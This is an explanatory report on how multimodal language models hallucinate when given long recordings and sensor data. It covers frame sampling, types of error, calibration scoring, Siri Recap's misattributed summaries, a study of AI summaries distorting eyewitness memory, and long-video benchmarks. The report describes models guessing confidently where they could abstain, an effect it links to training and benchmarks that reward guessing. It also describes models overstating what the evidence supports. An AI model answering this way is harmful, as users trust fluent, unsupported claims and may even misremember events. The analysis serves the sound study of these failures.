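# Hallucination and over-confident inference by language models given long, noisy recordings and sensor data

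## How a recording reaches a language model, and what can go wrong

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, video, sound or sensor readings as well as text. Companies and researchers now give such models hours of recordings from cameras, microphones, phones and watches and ask questions such as who came to the door, when the wearer last ate, or why yesterday went badly. A continuous recording of this kind is called a sensor stream, and most of it is irrelevant to any one question. Some answers include people, objects or sounds that are not in the recording. Others attach a real detail to the wrong person, as when Siri Recap, a feature of an always-listening watch, attributes other people's stories to its wearer. Researchers call this hallucination, which here means output that the input contradicts or does not contain. The person asking has usually not reviewed the recording,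 so a fluent wrong answer looks much like a right one.

### From signal to tokens

A language model works on tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, and the model first converts each one into a list of numbers. The model's context is everything it receives at once when it answers (instructions, question, recording), and developers measure it in tokens. Several leading models of late 2026 accept about a million. That is roughly 1,500 A4 pages of text, according to *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, a profile of a Google model by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis.

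Pictures and sounds have no words to split, so a separate network, the encoder, converts them into numbers. An image encoder typically cuts a picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. Another component, the connector, reshapes these lists so the language model can process them alongside text, and often combines several squares into one to shorten the input. An audio encoder works on slices of sound a fraction of a second long and registers which pitches are strong in each. Readings from a watch can go in as plain text ("14:05, heart rate 82") or through their own encoder.

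Long recordings use many tokens. *How does Gemini process videos?*, a post that quotes Google's documentation as of April 2025, gives 258 tokens for a still image and 32 for a second of sound. Google's software took one image per second of video. With sound and time stamps, a second of video used about 300 tokens, and slightly less than an hour filled a context of a million tokens. Google warned that the rates would change, but they give a sense of scale. At 300 tokens a second, a waking day of 16 hours would take about 17 million tokens, and a continuous week about 181 million. Nearly nine hours of sound alone would fit in a million-token context.

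Not every model accepts recordings directly. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026, accepts text, images, video and speech, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, released the same week, accept only text and images, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). To ask GPT-6.2 about a video, a user must first extract stills and transcribe the speech, and the model never receives anything those steps leave out.

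### What sampling leaves out

Frame sampling means picking a limited number of still images from a video because the model cannot take every frame. Some systems take frames at a fixed rate. Others take the same number of frames however long the video is, so they miss more of a longer video.

If a model receives 32 evenly spaced frames from a 26-minute video, the frames are 48.75 seconds apart. A 10-second event appears only if a frame falls inside it. If the event is equally likely to start at any moment, the chance of that is 10/48.75, or about one in five. In general, when frames are *g* seconds apart, an event lasting *d* seconds has a *d/g* chance of appearing, and it is certain to appear once *d* reaches *g*.

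To tell which of two such events came first, the model must receive frames showing both, and the chance of that is only about 4% if the events' timings are independent. If the same 32 frames are spread over a 16-hour day, they are half an hour apart, and a ten-second event has a 1 in 180 chance of appearing in one.

At one frame a second, the same event would appear in about ten frames. The 26 minutes would take roughly 468,000 tokens at Google's 2025 token rates, including sound, compared with about 8,300 for 32 silent stills. Google warned in its documentation that even this sampling rate may lose details of fast action.

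Sensor data is reduced differently, usually by averaging. A watch that measures heart rate once a second produces 86,400 readings a day. If the wearer's heart rate is 130 beats a minute for ten seconds and 70 for the rest of that minute, the average for the minute is 80, and the summary doesn't show the spike.

A newer approach lets the model choose what to load. Google's developer documentation describes a "static" default, which places one frame per second into the context in a single pass, and an "agentic" mode, in which the model requests particular stretches of video or transcript and adjusts the frame rate as needed. On one long-video test that Google published, the agentic mode cut the input from 397,600 tokens per query to 47,700, as PPC Land (2026) reported, while accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.5%. In this mode, the answer depends on the model requesting the right stretch.

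### Four errors in one kitchen

Suppose a camera on a kitchen shelf records 26 minutes of one evening. Lena chops vegetables at the counter. Her brother Tom comes in, swallows a tablet from a bottle on the windowsill and leaves, all within ten seconds. The radio is playing a drama in which a couple quarrel. Towards the end Lena reads a message on her phone, and her watch records her heart rate rising from 70 to 95 beats per minute. The next day someone asks a model what happened.

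**Invention.** The model reports that Lena put a pan of pasta on to boil. The recording contains no pan and no pasta.

**Misattribution** occurs when the model reports something that is in the recording but assigns it to the wrong person, source or time. For example, the model may report that Lena took a tablet when someone else took it, attribute a quarrel on the radio to Lena and Tom, or place Tom's visit after the message when it came before. A casual check misses these errors, because anyone who searches the recording for a tablet will find one.

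**Epistemic overreach** is making a claim stronger than the evidence supports, whether or not the claim is true. For example, the model writes that the message upset Lena. The message arrived and her heart rate rose, but the same readings would fit a joke that made her laugh, or a heavy pot she lifted just afterwards. If Lena was in fact upset, the overreach can be found only by comparing the claim with the evidence, not with the truth. For this reason, researchers who work with phone and watch data have begun to score overreach separately.

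**Omission.** The model describes the evening but leaves out Tom's visit. Every sentence in the account is true, so the account contains no hallucination. But if someone then asks whether anybody took medicine and the model answers "no", that answer is a hallucination, because the recording contradicts it. Omission also makes a low count of invented details weaker evidence that a model is reliable, because a model that describes less has fewer chances to invent and leaves out more.

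### How researchers sort the errors

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distorted or Fabricated?*, survey research on hallucination in video models up to January 2026. They define a video hallucination as text that is coherent and plausible but contradicts what the video observably shows, and they distinguish two types by whether visual evidence for the claim exists. In "dynamic distortion", the evidence exists but the model gets the timing, identity or setting wrong. In "content fabrication", there is no clear visual evidence for the claim. Their borderline example is a model that reports a person standing up, which is distortion if the video shows the person sitting down and fabrication if it shows no change between sitting and standing.

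| Type | Subtype | What goes wrong | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic distortion | Spatiotemporal dynamics | Order, duration or count of real events | Tom takes three tablets, one after another |
| Dynamic distortion | Referential inconsistency | Two people or two scenes merge | Lena takes the tablet |
| Content fabrication | Context-driven fabrication | A familiar object or setting leads to an action or event the video does not show | Pasta boils, because this is a kitchen |
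| Content fabrication | Audio-visual conflict | Sound overrides the picture | Lena and Tom quarrel |

The survey's categories don't exactly match the four household errors. The radio quarrel counts as fabrication in the survey, because no picture supports it, but as misattribution here, because the words were real and someone else said them. An overreaching claim that happens to be true contradicts nothing in the video, so it falls outside the survey's definition. Omissions also fall outside it.

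Huang and colleagues treat length as a condition that makes errors worse, especially the merging of people and scenes, rather than as a type of error. They class a video as long once it passes five minutes, which is short compared with a day of recording from a watch. Of the 19 benchmarks (standard tests) they list, eight cover order, duration and count, mostly in short clips. Only three cover merged people or scenes. Three cover conflict between sound and picture, and none tests that conflict in long video. Representative best results range from 92% on a test of events that models infer from typical settings to 38% on a test that includes comparisons of duration. Those two results come from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which date from 2024, so the differences between tasks are more informative than the scores themselves.

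### Candidate causes

Several mechanisms could produce these errors. They predict different things, so experiments can in principle tell them apart.

The simplest cause is missed evidence, as when Tom's ten seconds fell between two frames. If this is the main cause, a higher frame rate should reduce errors, most of all for short events. Evidence can also be lost after sampling. Huang and colleagues trace many errors about the order and duration of events to encoders designed for still images and to connectors that pool their output, both of which tend to discard cues about motion. For example, a single still of a hand near a mouth doesn't show whether a tablet is going in.

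Even when the evidence reaches the context, hours of irrelevant material can draw the model's attention away from it. Researchers can test for this by holding the relevant part constant and adding padding. Google's comparison of its two modes offers weak evidence of the effect. Removing 88% of the tokens raised accuracy by one point, so most of the material was unnecessary but did little harm on that test. *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the error of text models. One part of the bound grows with the logarithm of a term that depends on prompt length, and also grows as the signal relevant to the task weakens. Another part grows exponentially with the length of the output. Real errors may be far below this bound.

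Language priors are the expectations a model has from its training text before it processes the input. Because text about kitchens often mentions boiling pans, a model may report a pan that the recording doesn't show. If language priors cause such inventions, the invented details should be typical of the scene, and unusual footage should expose them. Huang and colleagues describe tests based on this principle. In one, a synthetic video shows a watermelon that stays whole after being shot, and a model may still report that it breaks. In another, researchers insert contradictory clips into about 9,000 edited videos and check whether the model's account follows the clip or the surrounding story.

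The model may also wrongly combine details from different events. For example, it may correctly detect Lena, Tom and the tablet but link the tablet to the wrong person. Every element of such an error is in the recording, whereas an error caused by the model's prior expectations can introduce things that are not. Giving the model more frames may not help, and might make things worse by adding more details to mix up.

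Finally, training may have rewarded the model for answering rather than abstaining. If so, it will probably still make up an answer when the recording contains none, even if the prompt explicitly allows it to decline.

These causes can act together. For example, a frame misses the tablet, the model fills in a glass of water from its prior, and its training makes it more likely to state this as fact than to express doubt. It is therefore rarely possible to tell from one wrong answer what caused it.

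### Confidence, calibration and abstention

Confidence is the probability a model attaches to a claim. The model may state it as a number, convey it through words such as "clearly" and "possibly", or leave it unstated in its internal probabilities. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the claims it makes at 80% confidence are true. Abstention means saying that the evidence does not settle the question instead of answering.

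The kitchen shows how much calibration depends on sampling. Say the odds are even, before anyone examines the footage, that somebody made a ten-second visit to take a tablet, and none of the 32 frames shows it. Had the visit happened, the frames would still have missed it with probability 0.795. By Bayes' rule the chance that it happened falls from 50% to

0.5 × 0.795 / (0.5 × 0.795 + 0.5) ≈ 44%.

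The empty frames have hardly changed the odds. A flat "no" would be wrong in 44 such cases out of 100, so the calibrated reply is that these images are not enough to tell. To give that reply, a model has to consider how far apart its frames are as well as what they contain.

Scoring rules often discourage such replies. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing never lowers the score. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so answering raises the expected score only when *p* exceeds one half. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses this second rule, citing earlier work in which Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for rewarding guesses. The original version asks a model 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software, without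 documents or search tools. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

From these grades Jackson and colleagues compute what they call a hallucination rate, although with no input to contradict, "guessing rate" is the plainer name:

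guessing rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted).

In autumn 2026 the leading models differed widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported guess rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates are shares of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Argon answered 48% correctly, so its 4% applies to the other 52%, which is about two wrong answers per hundred questions.

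Argon guessed less often than Carbon but also got fewer answers right; Carbon got 58% correct. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows a larger tradeoff on the version of the test used in September. Argon had a guessing rate of 15% and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had a guessing rate of 51% and answered 63% correctly. With wrong answers subtracted from right ones, the two models finished one point apart.

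The rates also depend heavily on the questions. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% within a month, after Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*). Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a "hallucination rate" of 4.2%, then 2% within about three hours.

The Artificial Analysis figures all come from text questions about facts, not from recordings. A model fails the coal coke question because it did not learn the number in training. With a recording, the answer may fall between two frames or be in the context among hours of irrelevant material, or no sensor may have captured it. A model that declines to guess about coal coke may still answer "no" about the tablet. GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept video, so its performance on the kitchen recording would depend partly on which stills someone extracted.

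## An always-listening watch that credits its wearer with other people's stories

Siri Recap is an Apple Watch feature that listens to the conversations around its wearer and turns them into short written summaries. Apple announced it in September 2026 and began beta testing it that autumn. It runs on the Series 12 and Ultra 4, together with a recent iPhone. Apple offers it as a memory aid. For example, someone who has forgotten which series a friend recommended can look it up in the Siri app.

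Apple decides for every wearer what reaches the language model behind Siri Recap. The model writes the recap from a shortened text instead of audio, and Apple deliberately leaves out who was speaking.

### From sound to summary

According to Apple's support documentation, the watch's microphones send sound to the Secure Exclave, a sealed compartment of the chip that apps, the operating system and Apple cannot read. The watch then encrypts the audio and sends it to the same kind of compartment in the wearer's iPhone, where software transcribes the speech and condenses the transcript. Apple says the devices delete the audio as soon as they have processed it.

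Apple aims to condense the transcript to less than half its length. The software strips out filler words, repetition, "non-essential language" and anything that suggests tone, and keeps the topics. The phone then sends the condensed text to Apple's servers with some contextual information, including calendar events and the wearer's city, according to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026). A language model on the servers writes the recap and returns it to the phone and watch. The recap disappears after one, three or seven days unless the wearer saves it.

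The phone's software performs a description step, turning raw input into text for a model to work from. In this case, nobody can go back to the input afterwards.

Recaps do not identify speakers or include the anonymous labels ("Speaker A", "Speaker B") that many transcription tools add, a technique called diarisation. A recap can still include a name if somebody says it aloud. Apple does not state whether the condensed text marks changes of speaker.

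Apple tries to select the right conversation. The software favours the one most audible to the wearer, and uses the length and clarity of the speech to separate the wearer's conversations from those of passers-by. It pauses while the wearer listens through paired headphones. Apple lists no such pause for sound from a loudspeaker, such as a television's or the phone's own.

### What the reviewers found

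Victoria Song tested the feature for the technology site The Verge. Tangermann (2026), in *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation*, reports that her watch summarised TikTok videos she was watching on her phone as if they were part of her own life. Song says this happens because Apple, to protect privacy, does not train the feature on the wearer's voice, so the software has trouble detecting when the wearer is actually in a conversation.

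A CNN reviewer used Siri Recap for several weeks and described the results in *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026), which IT Brief republished. A friend had told the reviewer about an acquaintance who was helping to produce a musical in Los Angeles, and the recap described the reviewer as the producer. Another recap, of a private talk between the reviewer and her husband, got a key health detail wrong. A third described a karaoke party she attended as music trivia. Dialogue from a television show and a video game also appeared in the app, looking just like real conversation.

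Some recaps were useful. One preserved a detail that the reviewer wanted for an article and might have forgotten, and another gave a good idea of a meeting to a colleague who had missed it. More often, the reviewer found them too vague to help. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) similarly concluded after two weeks of testing that the privacy safeguards limit how useful the feature is.

In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (404 Media), Cox (2026) describes an afternoon in a café. About ten minutes after he chatted with the barista, a recap of the chat appeared on his watch and phone. While he sat in a corner typing, the watch also captured the barista's talk with other customers about their holiday plans, a drunken night out and the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the article, the watch had summarised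 his partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call in another room the weekend before. His partner read the therapy recap and said it did not accurately reflect the session.

These failures differ in kind. The watch picked up real speech from the TikTok videos and the musical, but the recaps attributed it to the wrong person. The software mistook karaoke for trivia because it guessed the setting wrong. CNN's reviewer does not say what was wrong with the health detail, so it could have been misheard, attributed to the wrong spouse, or invented. In the café, the software selected the wrong conversation. Cox reports no false details in those recaps, but he would have had trouble spotting any because he had not consciously heard the conversation.

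These reviews do not establish an error rate, because the reviewers do not say how many recaps they received or checked. They had good reason to print the strangest ones, but they could only report the errors they noticed. Nobody can now score the recaps against the audio, because it no longer exists.

### How a story loses its owner

In speech, much of the information about who did what comes from the voice. "I" means whoever is talking and "you" means whoever is listening, and someone in the room can hear who is talking. They can also hear that a voice is coming from a phone, or that a friend has put on an accent to quote somebody else.

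In an invented example close to the CNN case, a friend tells the wearer over dinner, "Remember Ana? She rang last night. I'm producing a musical, she goes, and I haven't slept in a week." The wearer understands at once that Ana is the producer.

The microphone picks up all of this, but transcription keeps only the words. Without speaker labels, a reader can't tell whether the friend or the wearer spoke. The "I" is even harder to attribute because it refers to Ana, and only "she goes" shows that.

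Condensing makes the problem worse. The friend used 19 words, so a text less than half that length can have at most nine. "Producing a musical, hasn't slept in a week" takes eight and keeps the topic but omits Ana. Good software could include her name, but a design built around privacy has reason to drop names, and CNN's reviewer found that recaps omit them most of the time. Phrases that show where a story came from ("she goes", "apparently", "in this video") are also easy to mistake for filler. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, told CNN that much of a conversation's meaning lies in tone and in whatever Apple deems non-essential.

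The model on Apple's servers then has to write the wearer a note about their day. Suppose that of ten such statements, with no indication of whom they are about, six concern the wearer, three the other person at the table and one somebody absent. The model will be right most often if it attributes all ten to the wearer. It will then be right about the six that concern the wearer and wrong about all four that concern other people.

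The model can also leave out who said something. CNN's reviewer received a recap titled "Thanksgiving Week Work and Family Plans" that included the line "Reassurance given that there will be enough food", which doesn't show who reassured whom. Omitting the speaker avoids misattribution, but this was one of the lines the reviewer found too vague to use. When the input doesn't identify the speaker, the model can often only write a vague note like this or guess.

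Recorded speech loses its source in a transcript in the same way. People on TikTok often talk to the camera in the first person, as they would to a friend, so a stranger's account of a bad week reads like something a friend said in person.

This explains how missing labels could have caused the errors, but does not prove that they did. The speech recognition may have dropped a word in the story about the musical, or the model may have misread a pronoun that a label would not have clarified. To find out, researchers would have to run the same conversations through the same model with and without labels.

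### What a speaker label would repair

Three kinds of label could help. Anonymous labels separate the voices without naming the speakers. A voice profile of the wearer, which Apple chose not to build, would show which words were the wearer's. A source label would mark speech from a loudspeaker. The table shows what each could do for the reported cases.

| Case | Anonymous labels | Wearer's voice known | Loudspeaker marked |
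|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok videos playing on the phone | Separate the narrator from people in the room | Rules out the wearer as narrator, but not a friend | Repairs it |
| Musical in Los Angeles | Show that one person told the story, but not which | Shows that the wearer was listening; the model must still work out whom the friend meant | No help |
| Karaoke taken for trivia | No help | No help | Little help |
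| Strangers in the café | Separate the customers from one another | Shows that the wearer was silent, so the software could discard the talk | No help |
| Partner's therapy session | Separate client from therapist | The software could discard it, but a recap could still be inaccurate | Helps only if the session was a video call |

A voice profile of the wearer does the most to prevent these misattributions. It also wouldn't identify anyone else, since the software would only need to separate the wearer's speech from everyone else's. But the wearer's silence is an imperfect sign that a conversation doesn't concern them. Apple wants the feature to summarise lectures, where a student may say nothing for an hour.

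Speaker labels are also inferences, and software can get them wrong when two people talk at once or sound alike. A wrong label could make a recap worse than one with no labels, because wrongly telling the wearer "you agreed to pay" does more harm than "payment discussed". Labels also can't recover words that the transcription missed.

### Apple's case for leaving the speaker out

Apple doesn't identify speakers in recaps, to protect the people nearby, most of whom never agreed to take part. It compares a recap to the notes a person might jot down after a conversation. The devices keep no recording, so no one can forward one or be made to hand one over. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) quotes Tom Mainelli, an analyst at the research firm IDC, who sees Apple trying to "walk a fine line" between always-listening AI and respect for privacy. CNN's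 reviewer found Siri Recap much less intrusive than two rival devices, Amazon's Bee bracelet and the Plaud NotePin S, and thought that people nearby felt the same.

When Cox asked about the conversations he had not been part of, Apple repeated that it had optimised the feature for those most audible to the wearer. In a quiet café, the most audible conversation may well be between other people.

Apple also warns users in the Siri app that recaps "may omit, misstate, or misinterpret information", and its support documentation advises them to confirm anything important with the people involved. This is sound advice, and reviewers were testing unfinished software. But the same warning covers every recap, so the wearer can't tell from it that the line about the musical is less reliable than the line about the food. Calibrated wording within the recap would show that difference.

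Deleting the audio also means that a wearer who doubts a recap can check it only by asking the other people or relying on memory. Cox's partner could correct the therapy recap only because Cox asked, and CNN's reviewer caught the health error by remembering the conversation. These checks therefore work only if the recap hasn't changed what people remember.

### When a wrong summary changes what people remember

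Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested that independence with video in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. They first measured how good AI summaries were, then gave people accurate or misleading summaries and tested their memory of the event.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), an essay on the study, describes two simple, almost identical 25-second animations. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and walks over to the driver. One version has a stop sign at the junction and the other has a yield sign. The researchers gave each clip five times to ChatGPT-5.5 and five times to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025. They asked for a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts.

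Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details. Each contained seven to 21 mistakes, and 13 contained inaccuracies the researchers classed as critical. Twelve added things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles and pedestrians. According to one summary, the pedestrian shifted position slightly but never entered the road.

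The video's length did not cause this. At Google's 2025 rates, 25 seconds of video takes about 7,500 tokens, less than 1% of a million-token context. Frame sampling is also a weak explanation, at least at one frame a second. The moment of impact might fall between two frames, but a person falling and getting up should appear in several.

The prompt may have contributed. It asked for 300 words on 25 seconds of footage, which encourages padding, and its ban on speculation might have made a model less likely to report a collision it had only partly detected. The study used one prompt, two clips and two models that Google and OpenAI have since replaced, so it doesn't provide a general error rate. It does show that a short, clean recording doesn't guarantee a good summary.

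For the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and answered 12 questions with two options each. The key question was which sign stood at the junction. The researchers created the misleading summaries by editing AI-written text so that people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign, and vice versa. This let them measure the effect of changing one detail.

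Among people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. When asked whether the scene took place by day or by night, 96.6% answered correctly, so they had not forgotten the clip as a whole. Telling readers that an AI had written the summary made no difference, and neither did their trust in AI or their familiarity with it, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026).

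Part of the 38.8-point gap may reflect help from accurate summaries rather than harm from misleading ones, because everyone in the comparison read a summary and an accurate one names the right sign. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the text overwrote a memory, since someone who never noticed the sign would naturally give the one they had just read about. The practical result is similar for a person relying on the summary, who fails to catch the error either way.

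The experiment applies only partly to Siri Recap. Few people would come to believe that they are producing a musical. Wearers can probably catch errors about themselves most easily, which may be one reason the reviews mention so many of them. A detail about somebody else, such as the date of a husband's appointment or the dose a doctor mentioned, is much more like the sign at the junction, because the wearer heard it once and had no special reason to memorise it.

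In 1978 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns ran the experiments on which Sim and colleagues modelled theirs, using slides of a similar accident and more than 1,200 participants. As SmarterArticles recounts, misleading information harmed people's memory more when they received it just before the memory test than when they received it straight after the event. A wearer who reads a recap ten minutes after a conversation may therefore be fairly well placed to correct it. Apple designed the feature for people who open it days later because the memory has faded, and they are more vulnerable to its errors.

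## Error rates from two-minute clips to a week of video

Models can miss the main event even in a 25-second clip, as the crash summaries showed. Several research groups have measured whether models fail more often on longer recordings, using inputs that range from clips of under two minutes to a week of egocentric video, which records a person's activity from a camera they wear. Most of the results suggest that errors increase with length. But a longer video usually contains more events, leaves wider gaps between sampled frames and comes with harder questions, and any of these could produce the same trend.

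### Invented actions in longer clips

You, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images*, measured how often models hallucinate about videos of different lengths. They sorted videos from Video-MME, a widely used benchmark, into three groups: under 2 minutes, 2 to 10 minutes, and over 10 minutes. Models answered the benchmark's questions in their own words. The researchers counted an object hallucination when an answer mentioned something that was not there, and a behavioural hallucination when it described an action that did not happen. In one example, a model reports that a child washes a white bowl, when the bowl is only standing on the table. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that contain such an error.

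Both rates rose with video length, and the rate of invented behaviour rose more. You et al. plot the rates without printing percentages and do not name the models they used for this test, so it shows that the rates rose but not by how much.

A second test repeated the first at one, two and three frames per second, and higher frame rates produced more invented behaviour. This test is more informative than the first because the videos and questions stay the same and only the number of frames changes. It also suggests that missed evidence isn't the main cause of the invented behaviour, because if it were, three times as many frames should have helped.

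The scoring leaves some doubt about both results. You et al. compared each answer with the benchmark's reference answer and flagged any object or action that was in neither the video nor the reference. A reference answer can be as brief as a mention of the colour of someone's clothes. If the check relied mainly on these answers, it would also have flagged true details that they omit, and a longer video offers more true details to mention.

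You et al. explain the trend by a "snowball effect", in which a model misreads an early action and then builds further actions on the mistake. To test this, they divided each sequence into ten equal parts and damaged one part at a time, by blurring it or covering a random 20%. Damage to the first tenth increased invented behaviour most, and damage at the end had almost no effect. They attribute 76.7% of the invented behaviour to noise in the first tenth and 42% to noise in the middle. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be shares of one total.

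The pattern is consistent with snowballing, where early mistakes cause later ones, but it would also appear if the opening frames carried more information, such as who is present and where. Most multimodal models receive all the frames before they start writing, so an early mistake spreads mainly through the answer, where each sentence has to agree with the ones before it. Snowballing should therefore depend more on the length of the answer than on the length of the video.

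Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied answer length in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, using three older models and single photographs. Invented objects tended to appear late in a description. But when the researchers cropped the photograph to about a third of its area, or described part of it in the prompt and asked for other details, invented objects appeared earlier. They conclude that a model invents objects when it runs out of things it has recognised but still has to produce a complete and coherent text, and that length itself is not the cause. If the longer videos in You and colleagues' test drew longer answers, some of the increase may have come from the longer answers rather than the longer videos.

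You and colleagues also built a correction method called SHE (Sequence Hallucination Eradication), which needs no retraining. It takes the model's internal numbers for the words that name an action and compares them with the numbers for each patch of each frame. If nothing matches well, SHE treats the action as invented and removes whatever resembles it from the image data:

E′ = E − α (E·e / |e|²) e

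Here E is the list of numbers for an image patch, e is the list for the action, and the fraction measures how far E points in the direction of e. The strength α is larger when the match is worse. The model then continues with E′ instead of E.

You et al. tested SHE with three models on four collections of image sequences. After correction, between 25% and 47% of the descriptions still contained an invented action. In all twelve comparisons, this rate was about one to five percentage points lower than that of the best of three rival methods. The researchers report a reduction of over 10%, but their results table has no row for the uncorrected models. Three of the four collections contain sequences of only five to ten images, and the researchers say they have not validated SHE on continuous video, so it is unknown whether SHE would reduce the errors they found in longer videos.

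### More frames, different results

In *Beneath the Scores*, Gong, Sun and Liu (2026) also varied the number of frames, and their results differed from model to model. They used VideoHallucer, a benchmark of paired yes-or-no questions. In each pair, the basic question is about something the video shows, and the hallucination question is about something it does not. For the kitchen recording, a pair might be "Does Tom swallow a tablet?" and "Does Lena swallow a tablet?" A model that always answers yes gets every basic question right and every hallucination question wrong.

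The researchers tested three open systems. Video-R1 is a single model that reasons about the frames it receives. VideoMind uses separate modules for finding the relevant moment and answering the question. EVA is an agent that requests frames as it works, so its frame count is per request. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Frames | Video-R1, basic | Video-R1, hallucination | VideoMind, basic | VideoMind, hallucination | EVA, basic | EVA, hallucination |
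|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 81.1 | 55.5 | 74.8 | 63.8 | 88.5 | 46.0 |
| 32 | 71.7 | 45.5 | 76.3 | 64.6 | 88.3 | 45.8 |
| 64 | 64.1 | 41.1 | 79.0 | 62.3 | 88.0 | 45.8 |

Video-R1 got worse on both kinds of question. VideoMind improved by about four points on the basic questions and got slightly worse on the others. EVA hardly changed, and its scores suggest that it tends to answer yes.

Two of the seven question categories account for all of Video-R1's decline. In the category about how objects relate to each other, its accuracy fell from 72% to 4.5% on basic questions and from 68.5% to 5% on hallucination questions. In the category about fine details, it fell from 93% to 52% and from 63.5% to 37.5%, respectively. The scores near 5% more likely mean that Video-R1 had stopped giving usable answers than that it had begun to invent relations between objects. Inventing relations would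 make it say yes too often, which would lower its accuracy on the hallucination questions but not on the basic ones, and random guessing would score about 50% on both.

Gong and colleagues' results on ARGUS, a benchmark that scores freely written video descriptions for invented and omitted content, support this reading. Video-R1's hallucination cost, where lower is better, was 0.68 with 16 frames and 0.67 with 64, and VideoMind's stayed at 0.55. But on CG-Bench, which uses long videos, EVA's accuracy rose from 36.9% with 16 frames per request to 41.0% with 64.

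These results do not directly contradict those of You and colleagues, because the two groups tested different amounts of input. A ten-minute video supplies 600 frames at one frame a second and 1,800 at three. Adding frames may help until a model has more than it can handle, and that limit may differ between models. Neither study tested a wide enough range to show this turning point.

### A week through one person's camera

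*EgoMemReason* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on days of video rather than minutes. Its 500 multiple-choice questions are based on EgoLife, a set of week-long recordings by six people who wore cameras through their daily routines. For each question, the model may use only the video from before a particular moment in the week. On average, the evidence for an answer lies in 5.1 separate segments, and finding them all would require searching 25.9 hours of video.

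The questions cover three kinds of memory:

- 200 concern objects, such as where a bowl has been over several days or how many different items of one kind have appeared.
- 200 concern events, which the model has to put in order or identify from clues about time and place.
- 100 concern habits, such as where someone usually uses their phone.

GPT-5 described the video in 30-second clips, and GPT-5.2 drafted questions and answers from the descriptions. Wang and colleagues removed questions that at least two of three models could answer without the video. People then spent about 20 minutes reviewing each remaining question, and only 15% of the original candidates remained after the review. The reviewers substantially revised the machine-written answer material for 70.4% of the questions they kept.

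Of the 17 systems that Wang and colleagues tested, Gemini-3-Flash was the most accurate at 39.6%, followed by Gemini-3.1-Pro at 37.4% and the open model Qwen-3-VL-32B at 36.8%. GPT-5 scored 27.8%, and random guessing would score 16.8%. The next table breaks accuracy down by how many hours of video contain the evidence. Its last three rows divide the results of the smaller Qwen-3-VL-8B by type of question.

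| | Under 8 hours | 8–16 hours | 16–32 hours | Over 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 48.1 | 46.0 | 41.0 | 32.7 |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 46.1 | 40.5 | 38.8 | 31.0 |
| Qwen-3-VL-8B | 40.3 | 33.7 | 32.5 | 23.2 |
| Objects (8B) | 28.5 | 33.9 | 32.1 | 30.3 |
| Events (8B) | none | 31.1 | 23.0 | 13.5 |
| Habits (8B) | none | none | 43.7 | 37.0 |

The first column is inconsistent. Only object questions fall under eight hours, and Qwen-3-VL-8B scored 28.5% on them, but its overall score in that column is 40.3%. The comparison is more reliable from eight hours upwards, where all three models still lose about ten points or more.

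Accuracy on questions about objects barely changes as the time span grows, but accuracy on questions about events falls by more than half, to 13.5%. That is about the level of guessing (11.1% for putting events in order and 17.3% for identifying them). The stable accuracy on objects suggests that a longer span does not harm the model's performance in general.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of frames. Gemini-3-Flash's score rose from 33.4% with 64 frames to 36.2% with 128 and 39.6% with 512, then fell to 37.8% with 1,024. Qwen-3-VL-32B scored 32.0%, 35.2%, 36.8% and 36.2% at the same frame counts. The final drop is small, nine questions out of 500 for Gemini. Captions or a transcript changed the smaller Qwen model's score by less than half a point.

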